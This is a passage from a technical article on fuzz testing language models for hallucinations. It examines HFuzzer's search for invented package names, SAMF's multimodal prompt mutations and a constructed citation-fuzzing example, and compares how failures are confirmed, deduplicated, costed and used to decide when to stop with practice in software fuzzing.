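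A new kind of output is not necessarily a failure, since the first court case a model cites may be real. The tester could add the verifier's verdict and count "fabricated court case" as a separate kind. Reaching that kind would then be a new failure by definition, so the link between coverage and failure would no longer be a prediction. With so few kinds, the coverage score would also soon stop rising. HFuzzer has a diversity index but uses new failures as feedback.

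Ren and colleagues did not test any of these substitutes, but testers could apply the same controls to them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 prompts produce fabricated citations. If 60 of those 200 prompts (30%) and 232 of the other 800 (29%) reached a new cluster, then reaching a new cluster would barely help predict whether a prompt fails. If the figures were 30% and 10%, it would be a useful predictor, provided the difference remained among prompts on equally obscure topics.

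The tester should then run two fuzzers with the same seeds, mutations and number of prompts. One keeps prompts that raise coverage, and the other keeps an equal number at random. If the guided fuzzer finds no more confirmed failures than the random one, coverage is still useful for reporting which subjects the tests reached, but not for choosing the next prompt.

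## Steering the search by the failures already found

A fuzzer can also use the failures it has already found as feedback. If a prompt makes the target model invent something that no earlier prompt produced, the fuzzer can try related prompts next. Unlike neuron coverage, this method needs only the model's answers and a test oracle, so it also works on commercial models.

HFuzzer (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a complete system of this kind. (The lead author of the arXiv study is a different Zhao.) It looks for nonexistent software packages in a model's output. A tester can check package names against a register, as with citations.

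### From package descriptions to programming tasks

HFuzzer starts with the names and descriptions of 100 popular Python packages. A tester model reduces each description to three phrases, which state what the package works on, what it does, and some further detail. For example, a package called pre-commit is a framework for managing and maintaining "multi-language pre-commit hooks", which gives

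    (pre-commit hooks, managing and maintaining, multi-language support)

HFuzzer puts the phrases into three pools, one for each position, and gives every phrase a weight. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw one phrase from each pool. A phrase with twice the weight is twice as likely to come up.
2. Have the tester model think of packages related to the three phrases and write a programming task that those packages could solve.
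3. Ask the target model to write Python code for the task.
4. Show the target model its code and ask for the commands that install the packages it uses.
5. Look up each package and score the reply.
6. Change the weights of the three phrases according to the result.
7. If the reply named a hallucinated package, extract three new phrases from the task and add them to the pools.

In the paper's main example, HFuzzer drew the phrases "HTTP/2 requests", "handle" and "styled HTML page". The tester model turned these into a task about a small web server. The target model wrote the code and then recommended installing two packages, h2 and hyper-h2. Only h2 was on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages.

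Drawing the phrases separately allows far more tasks than there are packages. If each pool holds 100 phrases, there are a million possible combinations. Most of these don't describe any real package, but the tester model can usually find a sensible task that connects the phrases.

Asking for the installation commands separately avoids a common false alarm. The name a program uses to import a package often differs from the package's name in the registry. For instance, code imports opencv-python as cv2, so a fuzzer that took package names directly from the code would report cv2 as fabricated.

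### The score and the weights

HFuzzer sorts every package that the target model recommends into one of four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard library | Comes with Python, so nobody needs to install it | 0 |
| Existing | In PyPI before the target model's training data ended | 0 |
| Other language | Not in the classes above, but listed in Libraries.io, an index that covers many programming languages | 0.5 |
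| Nonexistent | In none of these places | 1 |

The hallucination score is the average number of points per package:

    score = (nonexistent + 0.5 × other-language) / all packages in the reply

The reply with h2 and hyper-h2 scores 0.5, since one of its two packages does not exist.

HFuzzer then multiplies the weight of each phrase it used by a factor that depends on the reply:

    hallucinated packages:        0.8 + 0.15 × score × new / (new + old)
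    only real packages:           0.8
    no packages:                  0.6

Here "new" is the number of hallucinated packages in the reply that appeared for the first time, and "old" is the number that had appeared in earlier rounds. If hyper-h2 is new and the phrases have a weight of 1, their new weight is

    1 × (0.8 + 0.15 × 0.5 × 1/1) = 0.875

The factor can't exceed 0.95, so a phrase loses weight every time HFuzzer uses it, even when it leads to a new failure. After ten uses, a phrase that produced the best possible result each time would keep 60% of its weight, and one that led only to real packages would keep 11%. An unused phrase keeps its full weight. The weights therefore steer the search mainly towards unused phrases and secondarily towards productive ones.

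If a reply names only hallucinated packages that HFuzzer has already recorded, the factor is 0.8, the same as for a reply with no hallucinations. This stops the fuzzer from collecting the same failure repeatedly.

The stronger pull towards failures comes from adding new phrases. HFuzzer extracts them only from tasks that produced hallucinated packages. Their starting weight is

    0.6 + 0.4 × new / (new + old)

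so phrases from a task whose hallucinations were all new enter at 1, when many of the original phrases have already fallen well below that. This resembles the way an ordinary fuzzer keeps an input that reached new code.

### What HFuzzer found

Zhao and colleagues used nine models as both testers and targets, and ran 1,000 rounds for each of the 81 pairings. They compared HFuzzer with a fuzzer they had adapted from earlier work on prompts. The comparison fuzzer began with tasks based on the same 100 packages, altered whole tasks instead of recombining phrases, and chose its seeds at random.

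HFuzzer found more unique hallucinated packages than the comparison fuzzer in 76 of the 81 pairings of tester and target model, and the same number in the other five. The paper reports an average improvement of 2.60 times, but this is the average of the ratios for each pairing, so pairings with very few failures have a large effect. For example, with Llama 3.3 as the tester and DeepSeek V3 as the target, HFuzzer found nine packages and the comparison fuzzer found one, a ratio of 9. The counts from all pairings add up to 2,876 packages for HFuzzer and 1,532 for the comparison fuzzer, an improvement of 1.88 times.

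The researchers ran both fuzzers three times on three of the targets to check that the results were not due to chance. They calculated p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least this large if the two fuzzers were equally good. The next table gives the average number of packages per run across the nine testers.

| Target | HFuzzer | Comparison fuzzer | Testers with p below 0.05 |
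|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 117.0 | 57.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7 | 41.5 | 8 of 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.8 | 1.3 | 5 of 9 |

HFuzzer's advantage is therefore well established for the two weaker models. For GPT-4o mini, the nonsignificant p-values ranged from 0.06 to 0.16. HFuzzer had the higher average with all nine testers, so it was probably better there too, but three runs with about five failures each are too little data to estimate by how much.

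The share of replies that contained a hallucinated package ranged from 0.26% for GPT-4o to 16.47% for Mistral 7B. A low rate can reflect refusals rather than accuracy. Qwen2.5-Coder's rate was only 0.66%, but it often refused tasks that other models attempted. HFuzzer cuts a phrase's weight most sharply when a reply names no packages, so it moves away from tasks that a model refuses.

A high failure rate does not necessarily mean many different failures. With GPT-4o as the tester, Mistral 7B recommended hallucinated packages in 30% of its replies, but it invented only 96 different names. With DeepSeek-Coder as the tester, the rate was 16%, but it invented 184. A fuzzer that maximized only the failure rate would have favored GPT-4o's tasks, although DeepSeek-Coder's tasks revealed almost twice as many different failures.

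In a longer, 10,000-round test of GPT-4o using phrases from 1,000 packages, HFuzzer found 46 unique hallucinated packages, about one every 217 rounds. All nine models in the study date from 2023 or 2024, so these results are better evidence about the fuzzer than about current models.

### Variety mattered more than feedback

The comparison fuzzer differed from HFuzzer in several ways. To separate the effects of these differences, Zhao and colleagues removed parts of HFuzzer and repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B as targets. The table adds up the unique packages from all 18 runs. The last two columns give the paper's average ratios between the full version and each reduced one.

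| Version | Packages found | Full version's advantage in packages | Full version's advantage in variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HFuzzer | 1,743 | | |
| No new phrases from failed tasks | 1,394 | 1.27 | 1.26 |
| Random selection instead of weights | 1,344 | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| Package descriptions instead of phrases | 873 | 2.06 | 4.40 |
| None of these parts | 82 | 56.68 | 116.46 |

The phrases made the most difference, perhaps because the tester models ran at a temperature of zero, so the same instructions usually produced the same task. A version that used 100 package descriptions without recombining them probably had little more than 100 different tasks for its 1,000 rounds. The version with none of these parts gave the tester model nothing to vary, so the model mostly repeated itself. A higher temperature might have restored some of the variety without phrases, but the researchers did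 not test this.

The advantage from the weights is less certain. With Llama 3 as the tester and Mistral 7B as the target, the full version found 95 packages and the version with random selection found 31. Without this one pairing, the average advantage falls from 1.39 to 1.29, about the same as the advantage from adding new phrases.

Even this smaller figure doesn't measure the value of feedback alone. Every use lowers a phrase's weight, which would make the tasks more varied even if HFuzzer ignored the replies. A fairer test would compare HFuzzer with a version that multiplies a phrase's weight by the same number after each use, regardless of the reply.

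The closest thing to such a test is an experiment that reduced the reward for new failures from 0.15 to 0.05. The researchers ran it on the two of 81 pairings that had produced the most packages (184 and 150). Chance had probably raised those totals, because the pairings were chosen for their high results. In the repeated runs, they averaged 150 and 132. With the smaller reward, HFuzzer found about 110 packages for each pairing, about a quarter and a sixth below those averages. This suggests that feedback helps, although each result with the smaller reward comes from a single run.

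The diversity index in the table measures variety using embeddings. The researchers converted every task into an embedding and grouped tasks whose embeddings were close together. The index is the number of groups plus the number of ungrouped tasks. Suppose a fuzzer writes three similar tasks about web servers, two similar tasks about photographs and one about calendars. If a group needs at least three members, there is one group and three ungrouped tasks, so the index is 4. If a single task can form a group, the index is 3.

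As with neuron coverage, the result depends on the settings. When the researchers tripled the maximum distance at which two tasks counted as close, HFuzzer's average index fell from 919 to 289. The comparison between fuzzers was more stable, with HFuzzer's index higher at all nine settings by an average factor of 2.36.

A strange or useless task also adds as much to the index as a whole group of good ones, so a high value should not be a goal in itself. Using phrases raised the index by 4.40 times but the number of packages by only 2.06 times, so some of the added variety evidently led to tasks that revealed nothing new.

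### Whether every missing package is a fair failure

A package missing from the register is not always an invention. Of the 46 hallucinated packages that HFuzzer found for GPT-4o, 34 came from replies in which the code was right but the installation command was wrong. In one, GPT-4o's code correctly referred to the package PyWavelets as pywt, the name programs use for it. But when asked how to install it, the model gave the command for a package called pywt.

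The most widespread case was pkg_resources, which all nine target models recommended. It is a real Python module that programmers have traditionally obtained by installing the setuptools package. A program can therefore be correct to import pkg_resources, but a command to install a package of that name is wrong.

Whether it is fair to count this as a failure depends on what the tester wants to know. It is fair in security testing, because an attacker could try to register the missing name and fill the package with harmful code, which would harm the victim regardless of why the model recommended it. Developers do follow such recommendations. In a case study that Zhao and colleagues cite, a package with a hallucinated name received over 30,000 more downloads in three months than one with a random name.

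However, pkg_resources is a poor example of invention, because the model has confused two names for something real. In a citation, that would count as a wrong detail. The distinction matters most for strong models. HFuzzer found between zero and five packages in each of its nine 1,000-round runs on GPT-4o, so one disputed name could make up much of a run's total.

The same question arises for several other kinds of name:

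- **Placeholders:** GPT-4o sometimes wrote code with a made-up name such as some_ml_library and a comment telling the user to replace it. The comment was honest, but the model then gave a command to install the placeholder. The failure lies in the second reply, not the first.
- **Packages in other languages:** DeepSeek-Coder tended to recommend jsonwebtoken, which exists for another language, when a task mentioned "JSON Web Tokens". HFuzzer gives such names half a point.
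- **Families of names:** Llama 3.1 recommended many hallucinated packages whose names begin with google-cloud. HFuzzer counts each one as a new failure, although they may all result from the same habit.
- **Recent packages:** HFuzzer counts a package as hallucinated if it entered the register after the model's training data ended, even if it exists now.

When the researchers took their phrases from packages newer than the models' training data, HFuzzer found 2,727 hallucinated packages in 18 runs, compared with 1,743 from older packages. They attribute the rise to unfamiliar subjects. But a task based on a new package may also lead the model to guess that package's actual name, which HFuzzer would count as a hallucination under its rule for recent packages. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

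A citation fuzzer needs similar rules before it starts, because its feedback will magnify any mistake in them. If a verifier wrongly rejects real reports from small organisations, a fuzzer guided by failures will count those rejections as failures and prompt for more and more such reports.

### Searching for the most effective mutations

HFuzzer learns which subjects to ask about, but a fuzzer can instead learn which changes to a question cause the most errors. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAMF, which does this for models that read both images and text. SAMF starts from UniHall, a set of 2,170 questions about images. Its nine categories include objects not in the picture, questions nobody could answer from the picture, and invented references.

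SAMF can change the text, the image or both. Its text mutations add irrelevant context or redundant instructions, complicate the sentence structure, mention a wrong answer and deny it, or cite an expert who supports a wrong answer. Its image mutations add stickers or writing to the background, include altered copies of the picture, or show several pictures and tell the model to use only one. Each mutation has five levels of intensity.

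A policy is a list of mutations with their levels. SAMF looks for the policy that causes the most hallucinations in each category, with separate policies for yes-or-no and open questions. It uses a fifth of the questions for this search, which it can run in two ways.

The simpler method is hill climbing. SAMF starts with a random policy, changes it slightly, and tries the new version on four questions. If the new version causes at least as many hallucinations as the old one, SAMF keeps it. It repeats this 16 times.

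The other is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. SAMF generates 1,024 policies and tries each on four questions. It then makes 16 further trials, each time choosing the policy with the highest value of

    average score so far + √(ln(t + 1) / n)

where *t* counts the trials and *n* is the number of times SAMF has tried that policy. The second term favours policies with few trials, since their averages are less reliable. Finally, SAMF runs the best three policies on all the questions reserved for the search and keeps the winner.

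This procedure involves little learning. About 98% of the trials take place before SAMF uses any feedback, so it mostly picks the best of many random policies. Four questions are also too few to identify the best policy. If all 1,024 policies caused errors on exactly half of the questions, about 64 would cause errors on all four by luck.

Zhou and colleagues report that the learned search took 37 minutes and hill climbing took ten and a half hours, 16.8 times as long. But the learned search ran on eight processors and hill climbing on one, so the learned search was about twice as fast per processor.

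### Hallucination rates with and without fuzzing

The next table gives the share of answers that SAMF's main oracle classed as hallucinations, for all questions and for the category of invented references.

| Model | All: no fuzzing | All: hill climbing | All: learned search | References: no fuzzing | References: hill climbing | References: learned search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 29.8% | 39.3% | 42.7% | 37.0% | 45.5% | 36.5% |
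| Qwen3-VL 8B | 32.7% | 49.2% | 49.9% | 19.5% | 22.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.7% | 36.4% | 38.7% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.0% | 48.9% | 51.3% | 19.0% | 15.0% | 14.0% |

Fuzzing raised the overall rate for every model, and the learned search raised it the most. But the learned search lowered the rate for references in all four models, even though SAMF had searched for policies that would raise it. The references category has about 200 questions, so the search had only about 40 to learn from, divided between two formats. The winning policies may have suited only those questions.

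Preset mutations, which involve no search, did better on references, raising the rate to 48.0% for Qwen2.5-VL, 28.6% for Qwen3-VL and 18.0% for GPT-5.2. Feedback therefore appears to have made the fuzzer worse in this category. The paper's results for Gemini 3 Flash with preset mutations are probably a copying error, because they are identical in every column to those for Qwen3-VL with learned search.

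The rate rose overall, but the change differed widely between categories. For GPT-5.2, the learned search raised the rate on questions about objects from 22.6% to 58.8%, while the rate on questions that test how models handle instructions fell from 45.6% to 24.9%. Questions about objects make up nearly half of UniHall, so they account for the whole rise in GPT-5.2's average.

Some of the reported errors about objects may come from invalid mutants, where the mutation changed the right answer. A sticker in the background adds an object to the picture, and a change of style can alter a colour the question asks about. Zhou and colleagues designed the mutations to preserve the meaning of each question, but they do not report how many mutated questions kept the same right answer.

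The oracle is another source of uncertainty. For open questions, it compares a reply with lists of right and wrong answers and reports a hallucination if the reply resembles a listed wrong answer or if a GPT judge matches it to one. By the printed formula, a reply that matches neither list passes. This is a serious gap for references, because a model can invent a title that no one listed. The oracle caught 90.5% of the hallucinations that human annotators identified, but it also raised many false alarms. The paper's figures imply that the annotators agreed with only about 55% of its reports.

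Zhou and colleagues also tried oracles that split a reply into claims and check each one against evidence, but these agreed less closely with the annotators. A simple severity score from a GPT judge agreed best, with 80% accuracy, compared with 74% for the main oracle.

UniHall's category of invented references covers more than fabricated citations. One open question shows a diagram of a language model's design and asks which paper it comes from. One model named a different real paper, and another gave a title that doesn't exist. In a yes-or-no question, the Gemini 3 models failed to recognise the source of a well-known diagram. All of these errors fall in the category, but only the nonexistent title is a fabricated citation.

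### Whether longer prompts explain the increase

SAMF's mutations mostly add text. They increased the average prompt length from 122 to 2,042 and the maximum from 1,455 to 29,086, though the paper gives no unit. Length alone might therefore explain part of the rise in hallucinations.

A long prompt could lead to more reported failures in two ways. It may distract the model from the question, which would be a real weakness, but one that can be found without clever mutations. It may also lead to a longer answer, which gives the oracle more text to flag. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that long contexts often produce longer answers and that their main oracle penalises wordy models. They recommend taking context length into account, but their experiments don't include prompts of equal length without the adversarial content.

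A tester could run that control by adding neutral text to the original questions until they are as long as the mutated ones. If neutral text raised GPT-5.2's rate from 27.7% to 36%, most of the increase to 38.7% would be due to length. If it raised the rate only to 29%, most of the increase would be due to the content of the mutations.

The rate for references fell under the learned search, which suggests that length is not the whole explanation. But the paper doesn't give prompt lengths for each category, so the policies for references may have added less text than the others.

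A citation fuzzer can avoid part of this problem by asking for a fixed number of references and scoring the share that are fabricated. It should still record each prompt's length so that the tester can compare prompts of similar length.

### A constructed run for citations

No published fuzzer seems to combine all these steps for citations. A search of arXiv preprints posted since June 2025 found none, though it did find studies that measure fabrication with fixed prompts, such as Naser's audit. The search did not cover company websites, code repositories or news, so a tool not described in a preprint could exist.

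Naser also argues that researchers have no reliable basis for predicting which models, fields or kinds of prompt will produce more invented references. That is a reason to steer a fuzzer by the failures it finds during the search. Recent models still fabricate references often. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), the share of responses with a fabricated reference ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%, and was 35.3% overall for the five models first released in 2026.

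HFuzzer's formula needs one change to work on citations. It rewards new failures more than repeated ones, which is useful for package names because invented ones often recur. Invented references rarely recur, as Xu and colleagues found when they repeated their prompts. Nearly every fabricated title would therefore count as new, and the fuzzer could stay on one subject indefinitely without losing reward. A simple fix is to group fabricated titles by their embeddings and count a title as new only if it starts a new group.

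The following run is made up, including all of its numbers. Suppose the Tarnholm Bridge is real. The seed is a request for four articles on fatigue in riveted bridges, and the fuzzer makes three mutants from it, using prompt features that have proved productive and, for contrast, one that should be easy:

- **Recent:** four articles on fatigue in riveted bridges, published since 2020
- **Narrow:** four articles on fatigue in the Tarnholm Bridge
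- **Broad:** four articles on steel bridges

The fuzzer looks up each reference in several databases. It should use ordinary software for this rather than a tester model. As *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out, a model with access to a database may still invent or corrupt details when it processes the search results.

The fuzzer records a fabricated citation when a reference names a real journal and issue but the issue contains no such article. One reference in the reply to the "recent" prompt is harder to judge because it is to a town council report, and no database covers those. The fuzzer marks it as unresolved and asks the target model three times, in separate sessions, who wrote the report. The model gives a different first author each time (Okoye, Brandt and Lindqvist).

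These answers conflict, so the fuzzer records a self-contradiction, which scores half a point instead of a full one because the report may still exist. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* found that when models cited real papers, they typically kept the correct first author and made up the others. Different co-authors are therefore weak evidence that a work does not exist, so the fuzzer compares only the first authors.

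For simplicity, each prompt has one weight, which starts at 1, and the fuzzer updates it with HFuzzer's formula:

| Prompt | Real | Fabricated | Unresolved | Score | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 3 | 1 new | 0 | 0.25 | 0.838 |
| Recent | 1 | 2 new | 1 | 0.625 | 0.894 |
| Narrow | 1 | 2 new, 1 old | 0 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Broad | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.800 |

The "narrow" prompt produced the most fabricated citations, but one of them closely resembled the title that the seed had produced. Its factor is therefore

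    0.8 + 0.15 × 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.875

and it ends up with a slightly lower weight than the "recent" prompt.

These weights would hardly change the search at first. The fuzzer would choose the "recent" prompt next 26% of the time and the "broad" one 23% of the time, compared with 25% each under a random choice. If every prompt ran ten times with the same results, the "recent" prompt would be about three times as likely to be chosen as the "broad" one.

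A tester with a small budget could make the fuzzer learn faster by raising the reward from 0.15 to, for example, 1.5. The "recent" prompt would then have a 33% chance of coming next and the "broad" one 15%. But the weight of the "recent" prompt would grow by 74% each time it produced the same result. After ten such rounds it would be about 250 times its starting value, and the fuzzer would rarely choose anything else. HFuzzer's smaller reward prevents this, because even the most productive phrase is gradually chosen less often.

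## How this testing compares with software fuzzing

When a software fuzzer finds a crash, testers rerun the input, merge it with any duplicates, cut it down to the part that causes the crash and pass it to a developer to fix. These routines work because the same input normally fails every time and the fault is in a particular piece of code. Each routine has to change for a language model, which may fail on a prompt only some of the time and whose failures don't come from a specific line of code.

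### A compiler fuzzer for comparison

FunFuzz, the compiler fuzzer by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, also uses a language model, but the model writes the tests and the compiler is the target. It runs five parallel searches, called islands. Each island has its own starting instructions, for example to concentrate on error handling, and prompts the model for programs in C or C++. FunFuzz compiles every program and counts how many lines of the compiler's source code ran for the first time on that island. It favours programs with high counts when it builds the next prompt. Every three hours, the weaker islands lose their lowest-scoring programs and receive copies of good ones from the stronger islands.

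The compiler's developers ultimately decide whether a crash or internal error is a bug. When the paper appeared, they had confirmed 80 failures, nine others matched known problems, and 30 were waiting for a decision. Someone who tests a language model usually has to make this judgement alone, using rules such as those for wrong details and unresolved references.

### Whether a failure recurs

FunFuzz counts a failure only after recompiling the program under fixed settings to see whether the compiler fails internally. One rerun is normally enough for a compiler.

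For a language model, one rerun is weak evidence. If a prompt leads to an invented reference in 30% of replies, a single rerun will show no failure 70% of the time. A tester who followed the compiler routine would then discard a real finding. Ten reruns will all show no failure only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). The tester should therefore report a failure rate with an interval, which is a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The next table gives 95% intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, a standard formula that also works for small samples.

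| Failures | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 30% | 27% to 33% |

The reply that first revealed a failure should not count towards the prompt's failure rate. If a fuzzer runs 1,000 prompts once each, and every prompt has a 5% failure rate, about 50 will fail. If the tester then reruns those 50 ten times each, about 5% of the reruns will fail, which matches the true rate. Including the original failures would give about 1.5 failures in every 11 replies, or 14%.

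A citation failure counts as recurring if a new reply contains any invented reference, because the same invented titles seldom reappear. Each trial for a contradiction needs new answers to both questions.

### Counting failures once

One fault can make a program crash on thousands of inputs, so software testers try to group the crashes that share a cause. FunFuzz groups them by a fingerprint made from the compiler's error message and its stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the failure occurred. It first removes file paths, line numbers and memory addresses, which can differ between crashes with the same cause.

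Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, checked how well such shortcuts work. They counted two crashing inputs as the same bug if a single fix stopped both crashes. Their fuzzers had produced 57,142 inputs that crashed cxxfilt, a tool that turns encoded C++ names back into readable ones. AFL, which compares the code each crash ran through, had classed all of them as unique. When the team ran every input on 812 later versions of the program, they found that nine fixes accounted for nearly all the crashes.

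Grouping crashes by stack trace did much better, but still split the nine bugs into 595 groups. About 16% of those groups mixed crashes from different bugs. One bug appeared in only two inputs, and both were grouped with crashes from other bugs, so a tester who relied on stack traces could have missed it.

It is much less clear what counts as the cause of an invented reference. Suppose a model invents one article about riveted bridges and another about canals. Its training data may have covered both subjects poorly, the prompt may have called for more references than the model could supply, or post-training may have favoured answers that look complete. Any of these could explain both inventions, and a search tool might prevent both. If a bug is whatever one fix removes, all of a model's invented references could be a single bug, or every invented title could be a separate one, since a filter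 that blocks one title is also a fix.

The tester therefore has to choose a rule, and the count depends heavily on it. Here are six made-up inventions:

| First author | Title | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Halvorsen | "Thermal Fatigue in Riveted Truss Bridges" | Bridges |
| Okoye | "Thermal Fatigue in Riveted Truss Bridges" | Bridges |
| Halvorsen | "Crack Growth in Riveted Girders" | Bridges |
| Brandt | "Fatigue Tests on Iron Rivets" | Bridges |
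| Halvorsen | "Silting of the Tarnholm Canal" | Canals |
| Brandt | "Lock Gates of Norland" | Canals |

The tester counts five failures if they merge references by title, three by first author, and two by topic.

The counting rule can also change which of two fuzzers looks better. If one fuzzer finds five invented titles on two topics and another finds four invented references that differ in title, author and topic, the first wins when the tester counts titles and the second wins when the tester counts topics. Counting titles is right for building a list of known fakes, while counting topics is more useful for deciding where a model needs better sources. If the tester publishes the full list of references, readers can apply either rule.

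The disputed fact is a more natural unit for counting contradictions. If 20 paraphrases all expose the model's conflicting answers of 1928 and 1931 for the year the Tarnholm Bridge opened, they count as one failure.

### Reducing a prompt to its essential part

A compiler may crash on a 200-line program because of only three lines. To find them, a tester deletes part of the program, compiles the rest, and keeps the deletion if the compiler still crashes. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues tried to shorten their failing cases before reporting them, since shorter cases save developers a lot of reading.

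Deleting a sentence from a prompt may halve the failure rate instead of removing the failure, so the tester has to compare two rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 120 replies to each version. If a prompt has eight removable parts, testing the original and the eight shorter versions takes about 1,080 replies, whereas testing eight shorter versions of a compiler's input would take eight runs.

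Undoing the fuzzer's own changes takes fewer replies. Suppose the fuzzer started with a request for four articles on fatigue in riveted bridges, then narrowed it to the Tarnholm Bridge, restricted it to articles since 2020, and raised the number to ten. The tester can reverse each of these changes in turn. This requires only four versions of the prompt, or about 480 replies.

Shortening a prompt, like mutating it, can change the right answer. If the failure is a contradiction between the answers to two questions, the tester has to shorten both questions in the same way and check that they are still about the same thing.

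### What each test costs

Fuzzers can test ordinary programs very quickly. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) describes a campaign in which AFL ran 63.6 million inputs on an image library in 12 hours, or nearly 1,500 per second. FunFuzz ran about 252,000 C programs in 24 hours, or about three per second, because a language model had to write each one. Kitten, a compiler fuzzer that alters existing programs, ran about 858,000 in the same time. Lu and colleagues name slow responses as a key obstacle even when a language model only suggests mutations for AFL++.

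Every fuzz test of a language model requires at least one reply from the model. A citation test also requires a search for each reference, and a contradiction test also requires a second reply and a judge's verdict.

Confirming failures can take more replies than finding them. If 200 of 1,000 prompts produce an invented reference and the tester reruns each of those 200 prompts 30 times, the reruns take 6,000 replies, six times as many as the search. Confirming 200 compiler crashes might take 200 runs. A tester with a limited budget could rerun every failing prompt a few times, then do longer series only for prompts that people are likely to use.

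### What a repair consists of

When a compiler developer fixes a bug in the code, the fix usually protects against every input that triggers the same fault. But Klees and colleagues point out that an unrelated change may stop a memory error from crashing a program without removing the error, so they also used sanitizers to look for errors.

Developers can train a language model further, change its system prompt, give it a search tool, or check its references before users see them. Checking references doesn't change the model, but it may protect users well because a register search is a fairly reliable oracle for citations.

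To check whether a repair worked, the tester has to compare failure rates before and after it on prompts that the developers did not use. A model trained on the prompts that the fuzzer found may learn to answer those but still invent references on related subjects. Holding out whole topics is safer than holding out individual prompts, because a held-out prompt may just paraphrase one used in training.

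Further training can remove a failure without making a model more accurate. For example, the model may stop contradicting itself because it now gives the same wrong date every time, or stop fabricating citations because it refuses every request for references. The tester should therefore measure accuracy and refusals as well as the original failure.

### When to stop

A fuzzer can run forever, so someone has to decide when more tests are no longer worth running. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) gives the example of stopping when a fuzzer covers fewer than ten new branches of a program in 15 minutes.

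The time since the last discovery is a poor guide to how rare new discoveries have become. In Böhme's example, after 12 hours of fuzzing an image library, AFL had gone about 18 minutes without finding a new path. After 24 hours, it had found a new path just 31 seconds earlier, although new paths had become about ten times rarer by then.

Böhme's alternative comes from ecology. A biologist who has collected 1,000 insects may want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. The Good-Turing estimate answers this using only the number of species that the biologist has seen exactly once. If *f*₁ is that number and *n* is the number of insects, the chance is about

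    U = f₁ / n

For a fuzzer, tests take the place of insects and distinct failures take the place of species. If 12 failures each appeared exactly once in 1,000 tests, the next test has about a 1.2% chance of finding a new failure.

To see why, suppose each test shows at most one failure and the tester shuffles the 1,000 tests into a random order. The last test reveals a new failure only if no other test shows the same one. Twelve tests meet that condition, so the chance that one of them comes last is 12 in 1,000. If the next test comes from the same process, its chance of revealing a new failure should be about the same.

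*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that this approach does not depend on the programming language or on what the tester is looking for, so it should be usable on language models. It needs some adjustments, however, because it requires the same input to give the same result every time. Böhme suggests treating a program's random choices as part of its input. For a language model, a test would then be a prompt together with one particular series of random draws.

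A reply can also contain several failures. If the 12 failures came from three replies with four invented references each, the Good-Turing figure (0.012) is the average number of new failures per test, not the chance of finding any. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) counts the tests that contain at least one result seen in no other test. Here there are three, so the chance that the next test finds a new failure is 0.3%. In the paper's experiments on ordinary software, the Good-Turing estimate led testers to waste about seven times as much time before stopping.

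The estimate also depends on how the tester merges duplicates. If 200 of 1,000 prompts each produce an invented title and no title appears twice, the estimate is 20%. It will stay near 20% as long as the model keeps inventing new titles at that rate, so a tester who waited for it to fall would never stop. If the tester merges the titles by topic, perhaps only 12 topics will appear exactly once, and the estimate will be 1.2%.

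### Why feedback breaks the estimate

The shuffling argument works only if the tests could have come in any order, which isn't true when a fuzzer uses the results of earlier prompts to choose later ones.

Suppose a fuzzer runs 950 tests on familiar subjects and finds two failures that each appear once. It then finds that requests about obscure canals often fail, and its last 50 tests, all about canals, add ten more such failures. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test finds a new failure is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. But the next prompt will probably be about canals too, and ten of the last 50 prompts found something new, so the chance is closer to 20%.

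Coverage-guided software fuzzers have the same problem. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing substantially understate the chance that a guided fuzzer will find something new. A tester who stopped when the estimate reached an acceptable level might have needed a campaign many times longer for the actual risk to fall that low. Lee and Böhme argue that the Good-Turing estimate is too high because it ignores how results occur together. The two errors work in opposite directions, but a tester can't count on them to cancel out.

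One proposed solution is to wait until feedback has little left to contribute. On this view, that happens when the number of results seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test this idea, partly on artificial programs in which they know how much code a fuzzer can reach. They published the plan before they had results.

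A tester of language models can avoid the problem more directly by freezing the fuzzer's weights and running a final batch of prompts. The share of those prompts that reveal an unlisted failure is an estimate of the chance of a new discovery. If three of 500 do, the estimate is 0.6%, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 1.7%. This uses 500 replies that contribute little to the search, and the result holds only for the mix of prompts the fuzzer was using when the tester froze the weights.

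### From fuzzed prompts to everyday use

A fuzzer selects prompts because they fail, so its failure rate is not the rate that users meet. Suppose 2% of users' requests for references concern obscure topics and 98% concern familiar ones. The model invents a reference in 60% of its replies on obscure topics and in 5% of the others. The rate for users is

    0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.1%

If the fuzzer has learned to spend 90% of its prompts on obscure topics, its rate is

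    0.90 × 60% + 0.10 × 5% = 54.5%

Both figures are correct descriptions of the same model, but only the first would help someone decide how far to trust its references.

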